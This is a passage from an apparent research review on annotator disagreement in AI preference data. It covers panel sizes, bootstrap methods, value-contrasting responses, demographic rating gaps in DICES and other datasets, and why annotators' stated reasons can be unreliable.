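With 40 annotators, about as many as OpenAI employed for InstructGPT, the number of prompts hardly matters. The 4,000 labels on separate prompts estimate the average only about as precisely as 430 independent labels would. Hiring 400 people reduces the error far more than spreading the same 40 people's labels over ten times as many prompts. If some annotators label much more than others, the error grows, because the average depends heavily on a few people's leanings.

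Adding annotators does not remove a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators may work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. If those conditions push everyone towards shorter answers, the average preference shifts that way too, even when the labels are otherwise independent. How strongly such conditions correlate annotators' preferences is still an open question.

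Homan and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the link between one person's labels on different items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested the effect of including this link in simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They used DICES, in which all 123 annotators rated all 350 conversations. One simulation drew new annotators for each conversation, and another drew one set and used it for every conversation.

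Keeping the same annotators made differences between models harder to detect. With the budget fixed at 1,000 labels, the best K rose from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error and for a second measure of the whole distribution. It didn't rise for the other metrics on which both simulations could detect the difference. Where the best K was 100, the true optimum could be higher, because 100 was the largest value tested.

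Not every preference dataset needs 100 annotators per prompt. When the same people judge every conversation, K is also the total number of people in the study, so raising it from 40 to 100 adds 60 people and their leanings. A design that rotates annotators can include hundreds of people with K = 4. The K = 100 design also covers only ten conversations, far too few to show where people disagree.

### Separate batches of annotators

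Crowdsourcing projects often divide prompts into batches and give each batch to its own small group of annotators. In the toxicity dataset, the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch. If three of them are strict, all 20 comments look more toxic, and adding more comments to that batch does not correct the error.

When Pandita, Welty and colleagues kept these batches together in their simulations, the budget needed to detect a difference between models rose from 500 labels to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for mean absolute error. Across all eight metrics, it rose twofold to fivefold, but these ratios are rough because the simulations covered only a few budgets.

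Batches also make it hard to tell whether disagreement comes from the prompts or the annotators. If 30% of labels in one batch are in the minority and only 10% in another, the first batch may have more controversial prompts or annotators with more varied tastes. Giving each annotator a random selection of prompts avoids most of this problem. If a project has to use batches, it should publish a code for each one. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that none of the datasets it assesses includes these codes, and that users may not always be able to reconstruct them.

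### Comparing groups of annotators

Comparing older with younger annotators, or one country with another, requires enough people in each group. On a single prompt, estimating the difference between two groups with a ten-point margin of error requires about 190 people per group, twice as many as estimating a single share with the same margin.

A few labels per group on each prompt can be enough to estimate a difference between groups averaged over many prompts, provided the labels come from many people. Suppose each of two groups gives five labels on each of 400 prompts, and the groups differ by the same amount on every prompt. With the variances used above, the margin of error falls from about nine points with 20 people per group to about four with 200, although the number of labels is the same. Having both groups judge the same prompts also removes differences between prompts from the comparison.

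### Resampling both annotators and prompts

A bootstrap that resamples individual labels treats 100 labels from one person as 100 independent opinions. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap avoids this by resampling people and prompts separately:

1. Draw annotators at random with replacement, as many as the dataset has.
2. Draw prompts in the same way.
3. Keep each label whose annotator and prompt both came up, and recalculate the result.
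4. Repeat many times and measure how much the results vary.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count copies when annotators and prompts are resampled with replacement. If an annotator is drawn twice and a prompt three times, that annotator's label on that prompt counts six times. Researchers measuring disagreement should leave out pairs that compare an annotator with their own copy, because those always agree.

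In the earlier example with 40 annotators and ten labels on each of 400 prompts, the true standard error is 0.0254. Resampling individual labels gives about 0.0077, less than a third of that, while the pigeonhole bootstrap gives about 0.0277. No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, and the pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overestimate the standard error.

The overestimate is larger when each annotator gives few labels. With 4,000 people giving one label each on the same 400 prompts, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives about 0.0164 when the true figure is 0.0122. Owen suggests correcting for this by subtracting twice the variance found by resampling individual labels. That recovers the true figure in this example, but in real data it can produce a negative variance.

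### Adding annotators where the first ones disagree

If the aim is to find contested prompts, a project can start with a small panel for each prompt and add annotators only where the panel members disagree. Giving every prompt a large panel wastes labels on prompts where nearly everyone agrees.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts divide people evenly and that 5% of people dissent on each of the other 900. Two annotators per prompt would differ on about 50 of the divided prompts and 86 of the others. Adding ten annotators to each of these 136 prompts would correctly identify most of them as divided or not. This would take about 3,400 labels in total, compared with 12,000 for 12 annotators on every prompt. But it would miss half of the divided prompts, because two annotators would agree on those by chance half the time. Starting with four annotators per prompt, and adding ten wherever they differ,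 would catch about 88 of the 100 divided prompts and take about 6,500 labels.

Adaptive panels distort the average disagreement rate, as in HelpSteer2. They also exaggerate disagreement on the prompts that receive extra annotators, because the project selected those prompts for their split first labels. If 5% of annotators would dissent on a prompt but the first two happened to split, combining their labels with ten new ones gives an average dissent rate of 12.5%. Researchers should estimate each prompt's split from the ten new labels alone, which average 5%.

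A project could also use the larger panels to estimate disagreement across the whole dataset by assigning the extra annotators to a random tenth of the prompts on which the first annotators agreed, and counting each of those prompts ten times. This would also show how many contested prompts the first round missed.

Lee examined a different two-stage method, for deciding which of two chatbots people prefer. It first spreads a small number of annotations evenly across prompt types, then concentrates the rest on the types with the clearest preference, where annotators disagree least. Lee proved that no such method helps much when the preference is spread evenly over prompt types, as it usually was in the chatbot data. A project looking for contested prompts should instead assign its extra annotators to the types with the most disagreement.

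### When each annotator labels only a few items

Some projects collect several labels for each item, but any two annotators share few or no items. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use such data to decide whether a language model could replace a human annotator. Earlier tests required the same people to label every item, which ruled out 11 of the 20 datasets in the paper.

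The AltRA-Test resamples items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel with alpha for the mixed panel. By default, it allows disagreement, measured as 1 − α, to rise by 10%. If the human alpha is 0.28, as it was for 300 comparisons from MultiPref, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.208. The model passes if at least 95% of the resamples stay within their own limits.

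In simulations with 100 items, models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed 88% of the time, and less accurate ones passed under 5% of the time. The results hardly changed when each annotator labelled only a few items. On real datasets, language models passed 71 of 201 tests with the researchers' standard prompting method. A model that passed with 300 items could often pass with about 100.

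The test doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't account for one person's leanings across many items. This matters little when each annotator labels only a few items, the situation Omar and colleagues designed the test for. It would matter more in a project where 40 people each label hundreds of items.

Passing the test also doesn't show that a model represents the range of human opinion. A model that always gives the majority's answer can raise agreement and make people look less divided than they are. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version that also rejects models that raise agreement too much, and another that tests each demographic group separately. On DICES, four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

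Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because a model answering at random sometimes passed when alpha was below 0.1. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below 0.2, but MultiPref was above it.

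## How the choice of people, prompts and responses changes the disagreement found

A large panel of annotators can measure a disagreement rate precisely, but that rate applies only to similar people answering the same question about the same responses to the same prompts. Changing any of these can change the rate even if nobody's values change.

### When all the responses express the same values

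Annotators can reveal a difference in values only if the candidate responses differ in values too. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If a chatbot offers four secular replies, religious and secular annotators can only pick the one they find kindest or clearest, so their choices give no evidence that they differ over religion.

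Suppose half of people choose a religious reply whenever there is one, the other half choose a secular reply, and people agree about everything else. If 15% of the sets of candidate responses include both kinds, two people chosen at random will differ on an average of 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% of prompts. If 60% of the sets include both kinds, they will differ on an average of 30%, even though the people and prompts are the same.

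Uniform responses can also raise the disagreement rate, because annotators with no preference between two nearly identical secular replies may disagree as often as an evenly divided population would. A high disagreement rate therefore doesn't show that the responses let people express different values.

### A survey of 15,000 people

Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied how much people's values affect which responses they prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people for the study in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for advice on talking to one's mother, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. They chose among four responses from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one of which was the model's default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for answers reflecting different values, then selected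 one response near each end of a value dimension and one balanced response.

About 70% of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight and are more accepting of social change.
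- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise matters such as the environment, tolerance, gender equality and a say in decisions.

The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression response as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average score of the responses they chose. In every country, scores clustered around 0.5, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

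The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced response. On the responses written for the survey, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

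To compare the models with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. They found that 41% of people's scores were at least that high on both, and concluded that the models' English responses match only 41% of human preferences.

This figure doesn't mean that the other 59% of people dislike what the models write, because the main scores leave out every case in which someone chose the default answer. That happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. Leaving these cases out was reasonable, because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given those values two of the four places. But those cases are direct evidence that people often liked an ordinary model's answer, even when they saw three contrasting ones.

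With the default left out, each score is also based on very few choices. An average participant saw 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. At the American rate, only about three of the seven choices remain. Someone who made three random picks among the three written responses would have a 17/27 chance of scoring 0.5 or more on a given dimension, and a 0.40 chance of doing so on both. If the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, a population choosing at random would produce nearly the same 41%.

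People probably did not choose at random, but the spread of scores is weak evidence of lasting differences between them. A better test would be whether a person's choices on half of their prompts predict their choices on the other half. The evidence that models lean one way is stronger, because each model's score averages many more answers and chance would not make almost every model lean in the same direction.

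### How similar models' responses are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' responses are, without regard to values. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

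These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same prompt would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common, and acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which they treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. The original study's pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

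Embedding similarity also can't show whether responses differ in a way that matters to annotators. A religious and a secular message of sympathy may share most of their words. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of model responses, the annotators were often divided, so people can still often disagree about responses from models that write alike. However, those responses may lack a contrast on a particular value.

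### Asking one model for contrasting responses

Developers usually generate candidate responses independently, by running the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of words. If each response has probability t of expressing traditional values, the chance that a set of four includes at least one is

1 − (1 − t)⁴

On the survey's prompts, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found at least one traditional response in 15% of response sets, averaged across models. That corresponds to about a 4% chance (t) that a single response is traditional. At that rate, a developer would need 23 independent responses for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional response, and more if some prompts almost never produce one. Sampling responses with more randomness did not reliably help, because responses with different wording can express the same values.

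The researchers instead use negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Each response can then depend on the ones before it.

One of their prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

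With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction doesn't mention either value, which suggests that the models could already write such responses but rarely did by default. The researchers acknowledge measuring the improvement only on these two dimensions. Asking for "diverse values" might still not produce responses that differ in other ways that matter to annotators, such as level of detail.

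### Training on contrasting responses

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether contrasting responses make preferences easier for a model to learn. They took opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset of personal conversations, and prepared three sets of candidate responses: responses from independent runs of Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and responses from negatively correlated sampling with Llama 3.3 70B.

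For each of the four values, GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed it. The researchers used these choices to steer two Llama models, either by showing them ten examples in the prompt or by training them in one of three ways. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means it found no overall shift towards the value. The table shows the results for the larger Llama model trained with Direct Preference Optimization.

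| Value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Negatively correlated responses gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where the 21-model responses did better (49.4% against 42.8%). One method reached 65% for survival values with the 21-model responses, so the researchers' claim that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from independent responses is a little too strong.

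GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the evaluation, so the experiment measures how well a model learns GPT-4o's version of each value. If GPT-4o's labels for traditional values favoured formal responses, its evaluation would probably count formality as success too. The researchers reply that they used the same judge for all three sets, so even a flawed judge could show which candidate responses make its preferences learnable. That is a fair defence of the comparison between the sets, but the training used no human choices. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would learn from real annotators, who are less consistent and care about many things at once.

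### Whether contrast exaggerates disagreement

When researchers choose contrasting responses, annotators will tend to disagree over values more than people would in ordinary use. Zhang, Milli and colleagues selected for contrast at several stages. They ran a pilot with about 200 people per country and gave priority to the two value dimensions that best separated them. For the survey, they favoured sets whose responses were clearly distinct. For Community Alignment, they drew on the kinds of request that had divided people most in the survey, and used negatively correlated sampling to produce three of the four responses in each opening turn. The dataset's disagreement rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often two chatbot users would prefer different answers.

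The aim is to discover differences between people, not to estimate how often they arise. A religious person may want a religious reply even if current models almost never offer one. A disagreement rate from ordinary responses also depends on what today's models write, so it isn't a neutral measure of how much people differ. If the next model offered religious replies more often, the rate could rise even if its users stayed the same.

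This seems a sound defence of the method, but it limits what researchers can conclude from the numbers. Researchers who want to know both what people disagree about and how often could include some sets of ordinary responses and report them separately. If annotators disagreed on 40% of contrasting sets and 10% of ordinary ones, pooling equal numbers of each would give 25%, which is not the rate for either kind.

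### How prompts are chosen

Kirk and colleagues showed how much the choice of prompts matters by asking PRISM's participants for three kinds of conversation: unguided ones, ones about their values, and ones about a subject that divides people in their community. Unguided conversations tended towards recipes, travel and popular culture, and those about divisive subjects towards abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

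The prompts also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. A researcher who collected only one kind of conversation would draw different conclusions about the same people's preferences depending on which kind it was.

The choice of prompts may also explain an unexpected result in the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions account for large differences between countries in the World Values Survey, but in the preference survey people differed within each country and hardly at all between countries. The World Values Survey has questions about subjects such as the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that requests for travel tips and writing help don't bring out the same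 national differences. The responses may also have contributed, since an American company's model wrote them all in English and professionals then translated them into the other languages.

The choice of prompts can also remove disagreement. When the Community Alignment team generated its shared prompts, it excluded politics, health, misinformation, hate speech and civil rights. It then encouraged annotators to raise religion, politics and other subjects that mattered to them in conversations they started themselves. As a result, the subjects most likely to reveal clashing values appear mainly in comparisons that only one person judged.

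### Who the annotators are

A quota is a target number of annotators from each group. Quotas can match the groups' shares of the population or depart from them, and this choice changes the overall disagreement rate. Suppose 10% of a population always prefers the religious reply and the other 90% always prefers the secular one. In a sample that matches the population, two randomly chosen annotators disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, they disagree 50% of the time. Equal numbers are better for comparing the groups, but researchers then have to weight the results to describe the population.

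A nationally representative sample matches the population only on the traits its makers chose. YouGov's samples matched each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. They could still have missed people who don't take online surveys, or differed from the country's population in religion. Participants answered in their country's main language, and in India half used Hindi and half used English.

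Community Alignment had similar targets but missed many of them. Its Indian annotators were 69% male, and half of its French annotators had at least some graduate education. Many people over 55 struggled with the annotation software and needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the team wanted to check their written explanations. Leaving out French people who don't know English may make the French and American samples more alike than the two countries' populations are.

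The team then recruited more people from the missing groups and selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not also balance education, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

Even a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a balanced panel for each prompt. About 12% of the American annotators were 55 or older, so ten drawn at random would include nobody of that age 27% of the time. Ten annotators are too few to compare age groups reliably, even when the groups are the same size. Suppose five older annotators all choose the religious reply and only two of five younger ones do. Splitting those ten choices at random into two groups of five would produce a gap this large about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence that age matters. Claims about groups therefore need many prompts, or far larger panels for each one.

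Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of people affects decisions based on their ratings. They repeatedly drew small groups of PRISM participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how the wider population rated that model. Groups of ten picked worse models more often than groups of 100. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that Americans overall rated slightly higher but non-white Americans rated lower. An average across the population can therefore hide worse results for people left out of the group that chose the model.

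### How demographic groups differ in DICES

DICES, the collection of safety ratings, is better suited to comparing groups because many people rated every conversation. For its set of 350 conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) aimed for ten American annotators in each of 12 groups, which combined three age ranges with four ethnic groups. They recruited 123 people and removed 19 for careless work. Nearly half of the remaining 104 were from the youngest age range, so the quotas were only partly met.

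In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these conversations together with 990 others that annotators in the United States and India had rated. In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% rated this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. Because the groups are so small, this gap of 34 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points. It is also probably larger than the gap in most of the conversations, because the researchers chose this one as an illustration.

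A statistical model of all 1,340 conversations gives each annotator and each conversation its own baseline and estimates how ratings vary with ethnicity, gender, age and education. Neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect, except that a mixed "other" category of seven people had a higher rate of unsafe ratings. Some combinations of the two did have an effect. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men or White women to rate one unsafe.

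Estimates for the smallest groups are very uncertain. Indigenous annotators without education beyond high school were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to rate a conversation unsafe. But the dataset has only ten Indigenous annotators, and the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference. Age seems to have a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to its results section, older annotators gave fewer safe ratings, but according to its discussion, younger annotators were more likely to choose "unsafe".

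Demographic traits and the batch a conversation came from together explained 28.1% of the variation in ratings. Including combinations of traits raised this only to 29.7%. The full model, which adds a baseline for each annotator and each conversation, explained 60.4% with or without the combinations. The batch had the largest effect, so demographics alone must explain less than 28.1%. Two people from the same group can therefore still give very different ratings.

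The differences between groups also depended on the conversations. Between the first batch and the last, which had more harmful content, White annotators' estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" rose from 7% to 13%. The increase was much larger among South Asian annotators, which could be partly because the first batch included annotators in India and the last did not. In a separate analysis based on experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was, Indigenous annotators' estimated chance of choosing "unsafe" was 20% for benign conversations and 53% for extreme ones, while for White annotators the difference was only 11 points. A study that used only benign conversations would have found a much smaller gap between these two groups.

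### How the question changes the answer

In DICES, the number of questions can also affect the result. Aroyo and colleagues asked 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, on matters such as bias and misinformation, and counted a conversation as unsafe for an annotator who answered "yes" to any of them. Suppose an annotator wrongly answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time. The chance of at least one error in 16 questions is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 28%. With the 24 questions used for the other 990 conversations, it is 38%. A longer questionnaire could therefore make annotators look more worried, and change how much they appear to disagree, even if their views stayed the same.

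Tamber and colleagues also found that agreement varied with the question when people judged the same AI actions. Kappa was 0.606 when annotators chose which of two actions they preferred, slightly higher than for leaks of sensitive information and much higher than for omissions. But these questions are about different things, and omissions were rare, so the results don't isolate the effect of wording. A project could isolate that effect by randomly assigning annotators to different versions of one question, such as "Which response do you prefer?" and "Which response would be better for most people?", while keeping the prompts and responses the same.

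## What annotators disagree about

Two annotators may choose different responses because they hold different values, have different tastes, or read the request differently, or because one of them missed an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give examples of all four among the contested comparisons in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Annotators sometimes disagree because their values differ. One MultiPref prompt, for example, is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists methods, and the other is a refusal on the grounds that physical discipline is not acceptable. An annotator who thinks hitting animals is wrong will prefer the refusal, while one who thinks owners should decide for themselves may prefer the list.

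Another prompt asks for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses are nonsense verse about cooking beans, so preferring one is probably a matter of taste.

One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to imitate database software: "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response the chatbot introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits for input. The user could have wanted either response.

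The last example is a request for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommends the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator, but an annotator who doesn't know number theory can only judge the responses by how convincing their explanations look.

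A researcher could identify disagreements caused by unclear prompts or missed errors by telling annotators what the user meant, or pointing out the errors, and asking them to choose again. Differences of taste and value would remain. The researcher could separate these by asking whether annotators mind what a chatbot tells other people. Two people who like different poems about beans can each have their favourite, but someone who objects to hitting animals will probably object to a chatbot recommending it to anyone. Personalised chatbots would therefore settle disagreements about taste but not those about value.

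Some disagreements belong to more than one kind. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of annotator disagreement, points out that people from different groups can interpret ambiguous wording in systematically different ways. A disagreement between groups may then look like a conflict of values when the groups only understood the request differently.

### Ten causes in two datasets

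Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied 100 randomly chosen contested comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of them then labelled 50 more comparisons from each dataset to see how far they agreed, and could assign more than one cause to each comparison.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
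| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

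Each column adds up to just over 160%, so the average contested comparison has about 1.6 labels. The refusal rows probably count some comparisons twice, once by the reason for refusing and once by how many of the responses refuse. For example, one response to a prompt asking for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" attempted an answer and the other claimed that nobody could evaluate the expression, so the comparison fits both "capabilities" and "one response complies, one refuses".

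Disagreements over safety refusals appear only in MultiPref. This may largely reflect its prompts, some of which come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests. The other differences between the datasets are hard to interpret because the samples are small. Nineteen of the 20 percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the sets of 50 comparisons. At that size, the 38% for verbosity has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the difference between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance.

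The researchers agreed moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. This kappa counts a match only when two researchers chose exactly the same set of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from unclear tasks or response style rather than from noise. Their labels are weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and their list of causes has no category for indifference or inconsistency. If two annotators clicked at random on the necklace comparison and happened to differ, a researcher who saw a 356-word answer beside a 53-word one would reasonably label the cause "verbosity".

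The researchers also labelled only contested comparisons. Chatbot responses often differ in length, so some unanimous comparisons must pair a long answer with a short one. If the "verbosity" label fit 38% of unanimous comparisons too, length differences would be no more common where people disagree than where they agree. Labelling a sample of unanimous comparisons mixed with contested ones, without telling the labellers which were which, would show how much each cause contributes.

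### Whether annotators can explain their choices

The annotators themselves are a more direct source. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected written explanations for about 100,000 comparisons in Community Alignment, 44% of the total, and NVIDIA's annotators also justified their preferences. But people are often poor judges of why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason.

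Wu tested whether annotators would explain a choice they had not made. Fifty people each judged 20 comparisons and explained ten of their choices, with only one response on screen. For six of the ten, Wu showed the response they had chosen, and for the other four, the one they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

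One comparison was about why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. Wu then swapped in the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the brightness claim. Some explanations instead matched the response the participant had originally chosen, even though the participant had not reported a swap.

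The experiment probably overstates how often annotators invent reasons. Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Their preferences also seem to have been weak, since they matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and coin flips would have matched 50%. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces but 33% to 50% when the swaps concerned their moral attitudes. Explanations may therefore be more trustworthy when annotators care about the subject.

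Wu also takes the result as a challenge to the preference labels themselves. The result is weaker evidence for that, because participants made their choices before the swap and never judged the same pair again, and people can choose consistently even when they are wrong about their reasons.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. To find recurring differences between paired responses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each example with a few features from a longer list. Typical features were using emojis and using paragraphs rather than bullet points. Each dataset had up to 32 features, and about four applied to an average pair. In the Community Alignment dataset, a language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations written by annotators matched at least one of the pair's four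 features. Only 33.3% matched any of four features that did not apply to the pair.

Correcting for chance as kappa does gives (0.604 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or about 41%. This shows that explanations usually refer to real differences between the responses, but not that those differences caused the choice. An annotator who invented a reason while looking at the responses would also mention a real difference between them, as Wu's participant did.

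An experiment could test a stated reason. If an annotator says she chose the short necklace answer because it was brief, a researcher could shorten the other answer to 53 words without changing its advice and ask her to choose again. If she still preferred the original short answer, brevity was probably not her main reason.

### Criteria that participants write themselves

CoVal, the later release from OpenAI's 2025 study, includes a partial test of this kind. Participants rated criteria for a good answer, including any they had written themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and a request to be neutral while taking one side, which left about 15,000 criteria for the 986 prompts.

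The researchers released two versions. CoVal-full keeps all of the remaining criteria, including those that conflict. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept, for each prompt, up to four highly rated ones that a single response could satisfy together.

The prompt "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal" shows what the shorter version loses. The full set includes three criteria that no response can satisfy together. One is to give only the economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Another is to include relevant Islamic context, and the third is to point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women.

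The four core criteria are a neutral tone, economic advantages with citations, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. The core set leaves out the Islamic context and the instruction to keep to economics. The core score is the share of core criteria met, so a response that followed that instruction would fail the gender equality criterion and lose a quarter of the score. Someone who read only the core set would not know that participants had disagreed about this.

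The full set also helps distinguish kinds of disagreement that a ranking of four responses would have combined. The participant who wanted only economic advantages may have read the request literally, while the one who wanted the drawbacks for women was more plausibly expressing a value. The preference for simple analogies looks like taste.

Scores based on the full set can give one person a lot of influence. For each criterion that a response meets, the researchers multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They then add up the results and divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 participants rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

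To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new sets of three responses to 140 of the prompts. One response was the original crowd's favourite. A language model rewrote it twice to produce the others, once to meet more of the criteria and once to be more helpful in general. Individuals preferred the response with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. This held for both versions of CoVal, and for both 297 newcomers and people from the original study.

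The scores matched the crowd's average ranking more closely, ordering 75% of pairs the same way with the full set and 76% with the core set. Averaging explains the difference. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, and that the scores favour the popular response in 75% of pairs. The chance that the scores match one person's choice is then

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

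The same set of scores can therefore produce both results. In this example, even scores that always identified the more popular response would match only 70% of individual choices, because the other 30% of people disagree with the majority.

On the original four responses, the match with the crowd's ranking was only 61% for the full set and 58% for the core set, even though participants had seen those responses before writing their criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the responses differed. That difference may explain the low match, since a model wrote the original responses to represent opposing viewpoints, whereas the later ones were three versions of a single response. The criteria may therefore be worse at predicting rankings when people's values conflict more.

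### Choosing one response and accepting both

Annotators who choose different responses for good reasons may still find both acceptable. If two people disagree about the necklace answers in this way, a chatbot that always gives the short one still gives both of them an acceptable answer. They aren't indifferent, because each still prefers one answer.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked participants which responses were acceptable rather than which they preferred. The participants were Malaysians from several ethnic groups, and the prompts covered local issues such as language policy, religion and workplace disputes. Three language models each wrote one response per prompt. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason, and could accept all three or none. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three people judging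 the responses to each prompt.

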